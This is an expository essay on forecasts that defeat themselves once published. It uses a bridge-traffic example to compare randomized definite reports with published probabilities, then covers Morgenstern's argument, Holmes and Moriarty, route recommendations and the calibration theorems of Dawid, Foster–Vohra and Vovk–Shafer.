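# Randomizing a definite forecast and publishing a probability: two remedies for forecasts that defeat themselves

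## Why some forecasts cannot come true once published

Unlike tides, people can read a forecast about themselves and change their plans. Investors read economic forecasts, voters read polls and drivers listen to traffic reports, and their responses affect the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call this causal influence of a prediction on its own target "performativity". The influence can help a forecast come true. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The influence can also make a forecast fail. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

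Sometimes people react so strongly to forecasts that no definite forecast is likely to come true once published. A forecaster who still wants to publish something can either choose a definite forecast at random and publish it, or publish a probability. These two remedies work in different ways and achieve different things, though they are easy to confuse.

### The bridge

Suppose a traffic service announces every afternoon whether a bridge will be jammed that evening. It says either "jam" or "clear", and every driver hears the same announcement. After "jam", many drivers take the train or stay late at work, and the chance of a jam is 0.2. After "clear", drivers who might have avoided the bridge head for it, and the chance of a jam is 0.9.

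Neither forecast is likely to come true once published. A service that always announces "jam" will be right on 20 per cent of evenings, and one that always announces "clear" on 10 per cent. Alternating between the two does not help, because any schedule of definite forecasts has a success rate between those figures. That is below the 50 per cent that a service with no audience could achieve by tossing a coin.

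A published forecast can defeat itself even if the service knows both figures exactly, along with everything else about the evening's traffic. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, whose 1954 paper Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, separated private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter the course of events. The service could make a good private prediction. If the chance of a jam with no announcement were 0.6, an engineer who wrote "jam" on a slip of paper and put it in a drawer would be right more often than not. Reading the slip out on the radio would spoil the prediction by changing the traffic.

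The example simplifies in two ways. First, the service makes one announcement to everybody, as a central forecaster of the economy does, whereas a navigation app can show different drivers different predictions. Second, the example assumes for now that the figures 0.2 and 0.9 stay the same from one evening to the next, although real drivers would presumably notice after a few weeks that "jam" tends to precede an empty bridge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner adopt a general form of this second assumption for predictive models, which they call statelessness. It means that deploying the same model always leads to the same behaviour.

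### Response functions and self-consistent forecasts

The response function gives the chance of the event for each report that the service might publish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction and y is the outcome that follows from it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For the bridge, y is the chance of a jam, and the reports "jam" and "clear" count as 1 and 0. Then R(1) = 0.2 and R(0) = 0.9.

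A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if the reported probability r still matches the chance of the event after people have reacted to it, so that R(r) = r. "Jam" would be self-consistent only if announcing it made a jam certain, and "clear" only if announcing it ruled a jam out. Since people who announce a jam on the radio don't claim to be certain, a weaker test would require only that the announced outcome be more likely than not once drivers have heard the announcement. That means R(1) above one half for "jam", or R(0) below one half for "clear". Neither holds at the bridge, so the difficulty does not come from a strict definition.

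A forecast is self-negating if publishing it makes the forecast event less likely. Both of the service's statements are self-negating. If the chance of a jam is 0.6 on an evening without an announcement, announcing "jam" lowers it to 0.2, and announcing "clear" lowers the chance of a clear bridge from 0.4 to 0.1.

A forecast can make itself less likely and still come true. If the chance of a jam on a holiday weekend were 0.95 with no announcement and 0.8 after the service announced "jam", the announcement would put off some drivers and still be right four times in five. The service has trouble because drivers react strongly to both "jam" and "clear". If few drivers had another way home, and the bridge still had a 0.7 chance of jamming after a "jam" announcement, the service could announce "jam" every afternoon and usually be right, however drivers would have reacted to "clear".

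### Matching overall and matching report by report

When a service publishes different reports on different evenings, its record can match events in two ways. An overall match means that the average report equals the average outcome across all evenings. A report-by-report match, which statisticians call calibration, is stricter. It means that, for each report, the event happens at the stated rate on the evenings when the service made that report.

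Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, covers both conditions with one general formula. His set-up fits the bridge: the forecaster draws a prediction from some distribution and reveals it, and the outcome may then depend on the revealed prediction in any way whatever. Write p for the report and y for what happens, with 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear bridge. Leaving aside the information about individuals that he also allows for, the two conditions are:

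- overall match: E[y − p] = 0
- report-by-report match: E[(y − p) · 1{p = v}] = 0 for every report v

Here E is the average over all evenings, and 1{p = v} is 1 on evenings when the report was v and 0 on others, so the second line covers one reported value at a time.

If the service announces "jam" on 900 of 1,700 evenings and "clear" on the other 800, jams follow on 180 of the "jam" evenings and 720 of the "clear" evenings. The total of 900 jams matches the number announced, but the individual reports mostly do not match what happened. The service was right on only 260 evenings, about 15 per cent, made up of 180 "jam" evenings and 80 "clear" ones. The totals match because the 720 announced jams that did not happen are offset by the 720 jams on evenings forecast to be clear.

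Suppose the service announces "jam" on a share q of evenings. If jams occur on a share 0.2 of those evenings and 0.9 of the others, the overall share of evenings with a jam is 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q), or 0.9 − 0.7q. The cancellation occurs when this equals q, which gives q = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53.

When a service publishes the same report every time, there is only one group of evenings to check, so matching overall also means matching report by report. The two conditions can differ only when the service varies its report. Perdomo identifies the overall condition with the guarantee that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, considered in 1954. They were looking for a single figure to publish, so the two conditions coincide in their case.

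### Morgenstern's argument of 1928

Oskar Morgenstern, the Viennese economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, raised the problem for economic forecasts in his *Habilitation*, a qualifying thesis for university teachers, published in 1928 as *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"). According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern wrote the book during a stay at Harvard and criticized, among others, the Harvard Economic Service, which used its "ABC curves" to look for regular patterns in the economy. He concluded that economic theory and statistics cannot, in principle, yield economic forecasts (quoted in Antholz, *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, 2006).

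He had several arguments for this, not all consistent with one another, as Leonard (2010) observes in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*. He argued that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the mechanisms behind prices were too irregular to support prediction. He also argued that consumers would form expectations from a published forecast and make it false by reacting to it. Unlike an astronomer's prediction about the stars, an economist's forecast can change what it describes. The first two arguments would apply equally to an unpublished forecast. Only the third depends on publication, and the bridge example isolates it by assuming that the forecaster knows everything else perfectly.

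Morgenstern argued, as Friedman quotes him, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared this to Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem would be worse with more than two people.

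In an essay of the same year, in Diehl's collection *Beiträge zur Wirtschaftstheorie* (1928), he was sarcastic about the business-cycle institutes then springing up. Practical men, he wrote, were delighted to hear that statistics would reveal the coming course of the economy and so let them avoid crises. But as with the bridge, if everyone avoids a forecast crisis, the forecast was wrong, and the service has helped its customers while making its own record worse.

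The argument's premise is sound, but its conclusion is too strong. Reactions sometimes push events towards a forecast, and those that push the other way may be too weak to overturn it. More generally, for numerical forecasts, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that whenever the response function is continuous, some number will be correct even after people react to its publication. Morgenstern's "doom" applies to the bridge service as long as it must choose between "jam" and "clear", but not to published forecasts in general.

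The forecasting disasters of the time did not settle the matter in Morgenstern's favour either. In February 1928 the Berlin business-cycle institute suggested that the German economy might move more calmly over the next few years, and the Depression followed. Antholz remarks that Morgenstern's finding seemed to be coming true sooner than anyone had expected. But a forecast can be wrong without having defeated itself. To show that this one did, one would have to know what would have happened if the institute had not published it. The German debate continued for decades with little evidence of this or any other kind. The first specialist article Antholz could find that compared published forecasts with actual figures dates from 1967.

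### Two remedies and three arrangements

The first remedy for the bridge service is a random definite report. The service fixes the odds, lets a chance device pick "jam" or "clear", and publishes the result, which is that afternoon's realized draw. The second remedy is a published probability. The service announces the chance of a jam as its forecast, without using a chance device.

The effect of a random report depends a good deal on when drivers learn the result of the draw. The service may announce it before they set out, or keep it in a sealed envelope until everyone is home. Drivers cannot switch to the train in response to a result they have not heard, so the two cases have to be treated separately. Together with publishing a probability, they make three arrangements.

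| Arrangement | What the chance device draws | What the service publishes | What drivers react to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random definite report, seen by all | "Jam" or "clear", at set odds | The realized draw, before the evening | The realized draw; the chance of a jam is 0.2 or 0.9 |
| Random report, hidden until people have acted | "Jam" or "clear", at set odds | The realized draw, after the evening; perhaps the odds beforehand | The odds at most; the chance of a jam is the same whichever report is in the envelope |
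| Published probability | Nothing | A number, such as "53 per cent" | The number |

The classical theorems on calibration show that a forecaster who randomizes can keep a good record even against a hostile opponent. They assume that the opponent may know the odds but must move before seeing which forecast was drawn, as if it were in a sealed envelope. The theorems therefore do not automatically apply to a forecast that everyone hears on the radio before deciding what to do.

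The two remedies are easy to confuse because the same number can appear in both. To randomize its report, the service sets a chance device so that it announces "jam" 53 per cent of the time. Drivers hear only a definite forecast, either "jam" or "no jam", and need not know the number. When the service publishes a probability instead, 53 per cent is the forecast itself, and drivers respond to it.

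The two remedies can also share a formula. Suppose that the chance of a jam falls in a straight line from 0.9 when the service publishes a probability of 0 per cent to 0.2 when it publishes 100 per cent. Then R(p) = 0.9 − 0.7p, where p is the published probability. This is the same expression as for the random report, with p in place of q, and the self-consistent figure is again about 0.53. Over 1,700 evenings the service could expect about 900 jams under either remedy. Someone who saw only the yearly totals could not tell which remedy the service had adopted, but a driver could tell at once. With the published probability, the chance of a jam is 0.53 every evening, so each forecast matches the chance of a jam that evening. With the random report, the chance is 0.2 on some evenings and 0.9 on the rest.

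The agreement between the totals also depends on that straight line. For the random report, 0.9 − 0.7q is an average over two sorts of evening, so it holds as long as the two response values do. For the published probability, 0.9 − 0.7p is an assumption about how drivers respond to a number they have never heard before, and their reactions to "jam" and "clear" do not guarantee it. They might treat any figure above one half as a plain warning of a jam. Announcing 53 per cent would then reduce the chance of a jam to 0.2, and the published probability would fail much as the flat statement did, while a chance device set to 53 per cent would still produce its overall match.

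## Announcing a definite outcome chosen at random

Under the first remedy, the traffic service announces "jam" with probability q and "clear" otherwise, and drivers react to the announcement they hear, not to q. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make the same assumption about a hypothetical education department that randomly picks a model to predict which pupils will graduate. The pupils respond to the prediction they receive, whichever model produced it. Drivers who knew the announcement was random might stop listening, but we assume for now that they react as before.

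### Odds that make the totals agree

At the bridge, the announced and actual totals agree when

q = 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q)

which makes q equal to 9/17, or about 0.53. For any other pair of reactions, the same condition gives

q = R(0) / (1 + R(0) − R(1))

The formula breaks down only if both statements are certain to come true once announced, and in that case any odds will do.

False "jam" and false "clear" announcements have to cancel out, and "jam" is slightly less unreliable than "clear", so the forecaster is slightly more likely to announce "jam".

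If drivers react only to what they hear, a fixed rota of nine "jam" evenings and eight "clear" ones would match the overall number of jams more closely than the chance device. Over 1,700 evenings, the number of jams would typically differ from the number announced by about 15 under the rota and by about 38 under the device (one standard deviation in each case), because the device adds its own random variation to that of the traffic. The device's advantage is that nobody can work out tomorrow's announcement in advance, which would matter if somebody stood to gain from knowing it.

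### How often the announcements come true

When q is 9/17, only about 15 per cent of announcements come true. A service that announced a jam every afternoon would be right 20 per cent of the time, but it would announce five times as many jams as occurred.

| Share of afternoons with a "jam" announcement | Share of evenings with a jam | Share of announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
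| 25% | 72.5% | 12.5% |
| 53% | 53% | 15% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

No choice of odds gets the service above 20 per cent, and the reason is general. Suppose that a forecaster has several possible statements, that h₁, h₂ and so on are the chances of each coming true once announced, and that the chance device picks them with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. The overall success rate is then

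q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …

The success rate of a forecaster who draws a statement at random is an average of the statements' individual success rates. The forecaster will therefore be right no more often than one who always makes the most reliable statement, and usually less often, since some draws will land on less reliable statements.

The argument requires the audience to hear which outcome was drawn and react only to that, so that changing the odds doesn't change h₁ or h₂. If the draw is hidden, changing the odds might change them.

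In the extreme case of perfect contrarians, every "jam" announcement empties the bridge and every "clear" announcement fills it, so R(1) = 0 and R(0) = 1. The formula then gives q = 1/2. Over 1,000 evenings, the service can expect to announce about 500 jams and about 500 will happen, so the overall frequencies match even though every announcement is false. A visitor who knew the pattern could still predict every evening's traffic by reversing the announcements, provided that too few people did the same to affect the bridge.

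Farina and Perdomo use a contrarian example of this kind, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Their standard for a mixture, which is a set of models with the odds of using each, is stricter than an overall match. They call a mixture performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. Tossing a coin between "jam" and "clear" fails this test badly. The public announcements would never be right, but half of the evenings end in a jam, so someone who wrote "jam" in a private diary every afternoon would be right half the time. The diary does well only because nobody reads it, but the test compares models on data that already exist, so the diary still has the lower loss.

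### Why suitable odds always exist

A traffic service that knew nothing about its audience could still get its total number of jams right by announcing each afternoon whatever happened the evening before. Its announcements would then be the outcomes shifted by one day, so over any period the number of jams announced and the number that occurred could differ by at most one.

A sequence like this, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present one, is a Markov chain. At the bridge, a "jam" announcement is followed by another the next day with probability 0.2, and a "clear" announcement is followed by a "jam" announcement with probability 0.9. In the long run, the service announces "jam" on 9/17 of the days and "clear" on 8/17. These shares are the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that if they hold at one step, they also hold at the next. If the service instead announces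 "jam" at random with probability 9/17 each day, rather than copying yesterday's outcome, it gets the same overall match.

If everyone were a perfect contrarian, the copying service would alternate between "jam" and "clear" forever. In Farina and Perdomo's example, a model's owner refits it to the latest data each round, and its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 in the same way. The total of its predictions matches the total of the outcomes, even though every prediction is wrong.

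The method also works when there are more than two reports. Suppose that the service can say "clear", "slow" or "jam", and that drivers react as follows. After "clear", the chances of a clear, slow or jammed bridge are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. After "slow" they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and after "jam" they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The stationary shares are then 19/54 for "clear", 13/54 for "slow" and 22/54 for "jam". Over 540 evenings the expected counts are:

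| Announcement | Evenings | Bridge clear | Bridge slow | Bridge jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 190 | 19 | 38 | 133 |
| "Slow" | 130 | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| "Jam" | 220 | 132 | 66 | 22 |
| All | 540 | 190 | 130 | 220 |

Each outcome occurs as often as the service announces it. Only 67 of the 540 announcements (about 12 per cent) come true, but a service that always announced "slow" would be right 20 per cent of the time.

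We can use the copying service to show that such shares exist for any finite list of reports, starting with the expected share of each report over the service's first n days. Passing these shares through the audience once more drops the first day and adds a new one at the end, which changes each share by at most 1/n. The shares therefore nearly reproduce themselves when n is large. Because there is a fixed number of shares and they always add up to 1, some sequence of ever longer runs has shares that converge to a limit, and that limit reproduces itself exactly.

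An infinite list of reports gives no such guarantee. If a forecaster announces the attendance at a rally and one more person than announced always turns up, the average attendance will be one above the average forecast, whatever odds the forecaster uses to choose the number.

The result requires very little of the audience's behaviour. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed a continuous response function to be sure that some single number would still be correct after publication. A random report needs no continuity, because the average outcome changes linearly with the odds even when drivers react in completely different ways to neighbouring statements. The forecast also has to meet only a weak standard. An auditor who checked whether the service announced too many jams over the year would find nothing wrong, and a road agency could use the number of announcements to decide how many tow trucks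 it needed for the year. But a driver deciding whether to take the train would hear a false statement on about 85 per cent of afternoons.

### A separate draw for every driver

All the drivers in the bridge example hear the same statement, so each draw affects them all at once. A navigation app could instead make a separate draw for each driver and send "jam" to some phones and "clear" to others.

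Traffic researchers have long questioned whether giving all drivers the same information helps. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modelled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, and the routes' capacities vary at random. Telling all commuters the exact capacities reduced their expected travel costs. Imperfect information did not always reduce them, because commuters could respond by changing their departure times in ways that worsened congestion. Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation in Congestion Control*, suggest that drivers get in one another's way partly because they all rely on the same report of past conditions and mistake it for a reliable forecast.

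The evidence on whether common information backfires is mixed. In the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information was counterproductive at first but led to more efficient outcomes in the long run, as users adjusted. *Mitigating Traffic Congestion* examines real roads, covering the spread of 511 services, a federally supported traveller-information programme, across 99 American urban areas between 1994 and 2014. Adoption was associated with a significant fall in congestion, equivalent to an estimated 175 million hours of travel time a year. The case for separate messages is strongest where drivers react sharply to a common one, as at the bridge.

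Suppose 10,000 drivers might use the bridge, and the app independently sends each of them "jam" with probability 0.53. On average, 5,300 drivers receive "jam". The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.53 × 0.47), or about 50 drivers, half a percentage point. On 19 evenings out of 20, the share who receive "jam" will lie between 52 and 54 per cent.

Traffic becomes almost as steady as the messages. If 60 per cent of the drivers who hear "jam" cross the bridge anyway, and 85 per cent of those who hear "clear" do, a common announcement brings either about 6,000 cars or about 8,500, depending on the draw. Separate draws bring about 7,175 every evening, give or take 45. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes a similar point about "hermits", his term for people who choose whichever of two routes they expect others to avoid. If most hermits expect the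 crowd on route A, they jam route B, but if half expect it on A and half on B, they spread over both routes and a jam on either becomes much less likely.

Steady traffic may still be heavy. The figures 0.2 and 0.9 are the chances of a jam when all drivers hear the same statement, and they do not determine the chance when drivers receive different messages. Jams will be rare if the bridge can carry 7,500 cars on most evenings, but common if it can usually carry only 7,000. The service would therefore have to recalculate which odds give an overall match, using the chance of a jam for each share of drivers who receive "jam".

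The separate messages come true more often than the radio announcements did. On an evening with a jam, the 53 per cent of drivers who were told "jam" received a true message, and on any other evening the 47 per cent who were told "clear" did. About half of the messages are therefore true, compared with 15 per cent for the common announcement, because one driver's message hardly affects the traffic and so does not make itself false. But the messages are no more useful than a coin toss, since jams are just as frequent among drivers who receive "jam" as among those who receive "clear". Two passengers in the same car could even receive opposite messages about the same bridge at the same hour, one of which must be false.

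### Noisy figures and route recommendations

Messages can differ from driver to driver without contradicting one another so directly. In *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014) studied drivers who repeatedly choose between routes A and B, knowing only what an operator tells them about each route's cost in the previous period. If all the drivers receive the exact figures and act on them at once, they all pick the route that had the lower cost. That route then has the higher cost, so next time they all switch back. Traffic engineers call this "flapping". In the paper's main example, the cost per driver is 2.2 when everyone takes A and about 1.57 when everyone takes B. The average cost is lowest, at about 1.21, when a fifth of the drivers take A.

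The operator can break up the flapping by adding a separate random error to the figures each driver receives. The errors average zero, so the figures are correct on average, though almost every one is slightly wrong. At the best split, the true costs are about 1.40 for A and 1.16 for B, and exact figures would send everyone to B. Suppose the error in the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 0.3. Route A then looks cheaper to about 21 per cent of drivers, who take it, and the best split carries over to the next period almost unchanged. In simulations with 40 drivers, a standard deviation of 0.6 kept traffic close to the best split over a longer run, while very small errors let the flapping return.

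Mareček and colleagues also tried sending everybody the same message. The operator broadcasts a range of costs for each route, always wide enough to include the true past cost, so nobody receives a false statement. Cautious drivers look at the top of the range and optimistic drivers at the bottom, so they may choose different routes after hearing the same thing. The method works only because drivers differ, since equally cautious drivers would all take the same route.

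In both schemes, however, the operator reports how long each route took last time rather than making a forecast, so the report can be accurate whatever drivers do next. The model also assumes that drivers take the figures at face value and don't consider how others will respond to them.

Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, consider drivers who do think about what their messages mean. The drivers know the rule by which a planner sends messages and how often each state of the roads occurs, but only the planner knows today's state. One example, given here in minutes, has two routes. In its most uncertain case, good and bad days are equally likely. When empty, route 1 takes 20 minutes, and route 2 takes 26 minutes on bad days and 10 on good days. The travel time on either route rises by one minute for every 10% of all drivers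 who take it.

When drivers have no information, 40 per cent take route 1 and the average trip lasts 24 minutes. If the planner announces the state of route 2 to everyone, the average is still 24 minutes, because 80 per cent of drivers take route 1 on bad days and all drivers take route 2 on good days. The best split would put 65 per cent on route 1 on bad days and 25 per cent on good days, for an average of 23.15 minutes. The planner can achieve this split by privately recommending route 1 to those shares of drivers, chosen at random.

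The drivers have good reason to comply. A driver who receives a recommendation for route 1 can work out that today is a bad day with probability 0.65/(0.65 + 0.25), or about 72 per cent. Given that probability, she can expect a trip of 25.4 minutes on route 1 and 26.2 on route 2. A driver who receives a recommendation for route 2 can expect 21.3 minutes there and 23.8 on route 1. Ambrogio and colleagues call a rule obedient when drivers have good reason to follow its recommendations, and they prove that a planner can use obedient route recommendations to produce any traffic flow she could produce with private messages of this kind.

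They also show how to remove the half percentage point of random variation that independent draws leave. In effect, the planner arranges the drivers in a circle, spins a pointer, and recommends route 1 to the first 65 per cent after the place where it stops. Each driver has the same odds as before, but the share is now exact.

A recommendation does not have to describe the traffic. On a good day, a quarter of the drivers spend 22.5 minutes on route 1 while the others spend only 17.5 on route 2, but the advice to take route 1 was still sensible given what those drivers could know. Two neighbours can also reasonably get different recommendations, since the scheme depends on their taking different routes. Drivers have reason to follow the recommendations because they convey some of the planner's knowledge about the roads. Separate draws of "jam" and "clear" at fixed odds contain none of that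 knowledge, so drivers have no comparable reason to act on them.

People have followed private recommendations of this sort in the laboratory. In Zhu and Savla's (2022) *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, 33 students each made 100 choices among three routes, playing one at a time alongside simulated drivers. Each round, the computer recommended a route according to an obedient random rule and displayed a rating based on earlier participants' reviews of the recommendations. The students took the recommended route about 87 per cent of the time. But the experimenters had told them to follow the recommendations in proportion to the displayed rating, and part of their pay depended on choosing much as earlier participants had. The result shows that such a scheme can work when people are asked to cooperate, but it is weaker evidence of what drivers would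 do on their own.

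## When the random draw stays hidden until people have acted

In the schemes described so far, drivers learn the result of the draw, or receive a message that depends on it, before they set out. But random choice earned its good reputation from classic results in game theory and the statistics of forecasting, where the other side has to act while the draw is still hidden.

### Holmes and Moriarty

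Morgenstern compared forecasting to Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes in 1928 and returned to the pursuit in a 1935 paper. Sakai's *Critical Reassessment of Zero-Sum Games* describes it as an unsolved puzzle in both works. Morgenstern and von Neumann solved it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by treating it as a game. In the story, which Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells, Holmes hopes to escape from Dover to the Continent, and the only stop before Dover is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

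Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty these payoffs:

| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes on to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. Moriarty's worst result is to wait at Canterbury while Holmes sails from Dover. The exact figures are subjective, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out, but once they are set, the best odds can be calculated from them.

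If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p, his expected payoff is 150p − 50 when Holmes goes there too, and 100 − 100p when Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when p is 0.6, which gives Moriarty an expected payoff of 40 whatever Holmes does. By the same reasoning, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4, which keeps Moriarty's expected payoff at 40 wherever he goes. With these probabilities, the two men meet 48 per cent of the time. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 0.36, is the one in Conan Doyle's story, where Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover.

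Neither man loses anything if his enemy learns his odds. Holmes could publish his, and Moriarty would still expect only 40. But if Moriarty sees which ticket Holmes has drawn, he gets 100 every time. A leak in the other direction is just as damaging to Moriarty. If Holmes knows where Moriarty will get off, he always picks the other station, and Moriarty averages −20 with his odds of 0.6 and 0.4. Moriarty would then do better to go to Dover for certain, which gives him 0.

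A forecaster is like Moriarty, who succeeds by matching what Holmes does, and a contrarian audience is like Holmes, who succeeds by avoiding a match. Drivers who always do the opposite of what they hear predicted can make every broadcast report false. But if a coin toss decides the report and it stays in a sealed envelope until they have acted, it will be right half the time, whether or not they jam the bridge.

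But the envelope does not make flat statements calibrated. If the bridge jams on half of all evenings, jams will follow half of the hidden "jam" reports and half of the hidden "clear" reports. Calibration would require a jam after every "jam" report and no jams after "clear" reports. In the theorems on calibration, the forecaster can therefore draw from a list of probabilities, such as 30 per cent and 60 per cent, instead of two flat statements.

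### Why every fixed method fails somewhere

The statistician Philip Dawid started the debate in 1982 with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. The paper considers a forecaster with coherent beliefs, meaning beliefs that obey the laws of probability and change only in response to new evidence. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. She may be wrong, and if her record turns out badly, she cannot adjust her later forecasts to compensate without giving up coherence. This conflict would disappear if some set of beliefs were calibrated whatever happened. Dawid doubted that any such set existed but did not rule it out.

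Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a single page. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance of rain is x, the actual chance is

- x + 1/2, when x is at most 1/2
- 1 − x, when x is more than 1/2

It rains with probability 0.8 after a forecast of 30 per cent and with probability 0.3 after a forecast of 70 per cent. In the terms used for the bridge, this response function has no fixed point, which is possible because it jumps at 1/2. Whatever number the forecaster keeps announcing, the share of those days on which it rains approaches a different number.

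Oakes needed only to show that the match is never exact, and his rule for the weather lets a forecaster come fairly close. One who always says 51 per cent will see rain on 49 per cent of days. Later writers usually cite a harsher rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Rain follows a forecast of 49 per cent and a dry day follows a forecast of 50 per cent, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this rule to Dawid's published reply to Oakes and, before that, to a 1963 essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, notes that a forecaster facing it fails even a crude test with only two groups of days, those with forecasts below 50 per cent and the rest.

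This can happen even if the forecasts have no effect on the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed method, anyone who knows it can work out each forecast from the weather so far, and can therefore write down in advance a sequence of wet and dry days that defeats the method. In Dawid's example, if a computer can carry out the forecaster's method, a computer can also generate the sequence, so a second forecaster who knew the first one's method could predict every day correctly. But the same procedure can be used to produce a different sequence that defeats the second forecaster.

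It is less clear how much this should worry an ordinary forecaster. According to Belot, the statistician Mark Schervish showed in the same 1985 discussion that uncountably many sequences defeat any given method. Dawid answered elsewhere that any Bayesian forecaster whose method a computer can carry out assigns probability zero to the set of sequences that defeat it. Belot replies that these sequences are nevertheless typical in a topological sense, so Bayesian forecasters are certain of succeeding at something at which they typically fail. But "typical" here refers to all conceivable sequences of wet and dry days, and real weather has no tendency to produce the ones that defeat a particular forecaster, though an audience that reacts to forecasts might have such a tendency.

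### Foster and Vohra's theorem

In 1998 Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any sequence at all. Their result involves no assumptions about how the weather comes about. It is easiest to picture as a game against a rainmaker who controls the weather and wants to ruin the forecaster's record. Each day goes as follows:

1. Both players know all the past forecasts and all the past weather.
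2. The forecaster sets odds on several numbers, for example 30 per cent with probability 1/2 and 60 per cent with probability 1/2.
3. The rainmaker decides whether it will rain. She may know the forecaster's method and today's odds, but not today's draw.
4. The chance device picks one of the numbers, which goes into the record together with the weather.

Foster and Vohra describe an opponent who picks the whole sequence at the start. Later authors usually let the opponent adapt from day to day, seeing everything the forecaster does except the randomization (Gupta and Ramdas 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). Given enough days, the forecaster can still bring the average gap between the forecasts and the frequency of rain as close to zero as he likes, with a probability as close to one as he likes. Gupta and Ramdas prove that in general the error cannot shrink faster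 than in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days, so reducing it to a tenth takes at least about a hundred times as long.

The economist Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995. It uses the minimax theorem, which von Neumann published in 1928, the year of Morgenstern's book. Hart (2018) lays out the proof in three steps in *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics*.

He first limits the forecaster to a finite list of numbers, say the whole percentages from 0 to 100, and the game to a fixed number of days. Each player then has finitely many strategies, and we can treat the calibration error as the forecaster's loss and the rainmaker's gain.

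Next, suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds if she randomizes. Each morning he can work out the chance of rain and announce it to the nearest whole per cent. If the game is long enough, it will rain on about 30 per cent of the days for which he announces 30 per cent, and likewise for every number he uses often. He can therefore be calibrated, apart from small errors due to rounding and luck.

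The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the rainmaker. If a player has a good enough reply to every strategy the opponent might adopt, including random ones, then the player has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them. The proof shows that suitable odds exist but gives no convenient way to find them, although other authors have since supplied simple procedures.

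The middle step depends on keeping the draw hidden. A rainmaker who cannot see today's draw must choose a chance of rain that does not depend on it, so there is a correct probability for the forecaster to announce. If she can see the draw before acting, knowing her strategy may not help him. For example, if he knows that it will rain if and only if he announces a chance below 50 per cent, any forecast he makes will be inaccurate.

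### One day of the game in numbers

Vovk and Shafer apply the minimax theorem to one day at a time. They test the forecaster with a sceptic who bets at the forecast odds. If the forecast is p, he can buy or sell tickets that cost p and pay 1 if it rains. The forecasts are bad if he can grow rich without limit and without ever risking bankruptcy. Each day, before the forecast, he has to reveal how many tickets he would buy or sell at every possible price.

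Suppose the sceptic plans to buy one ticket at any price below 0.5 and to sell one at any other price, and the forecaster draws 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chances. If it rains, the sceptic gains 0.51 when the draw is 0.49 and loses 0.49 when it is 0.51. If it stays dry, he loses 0.49 when the draw is 0.49 and gains 0.51 when it is 0.51. His expected gain is 0.01 in either case, and the forecaster could reduce it further by choosing two numbers closer to 0.5.

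If the rainmaker sees the draw before she acts, she makes it rain when the forecast is 0.49 and keeps it dry when it is 0.51, and the sceptic gains 0.51 every day. The forecaster uses the same numbers with the same odds as before, but the sceptic gains 51 times as much.

The general argument follows Hart's. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's chance of rain, he could announce it, and the sceptic could not profit on average, however many tickets he bought at a fair price. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can find odds that keep the sceptic's expected gain below any small allowance, whether or not it rains. Vovk and Shafer halve the allowance every day, so the allowances add up to a fixed small sum even over an endless series. The sceptic can then grow rich without limit only if the chance device misbehaves. Since his betting plan can represent any statistical test, or several combined,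 the forecaster can pass whatever tests the sceptic specifies in advance, including calibration.

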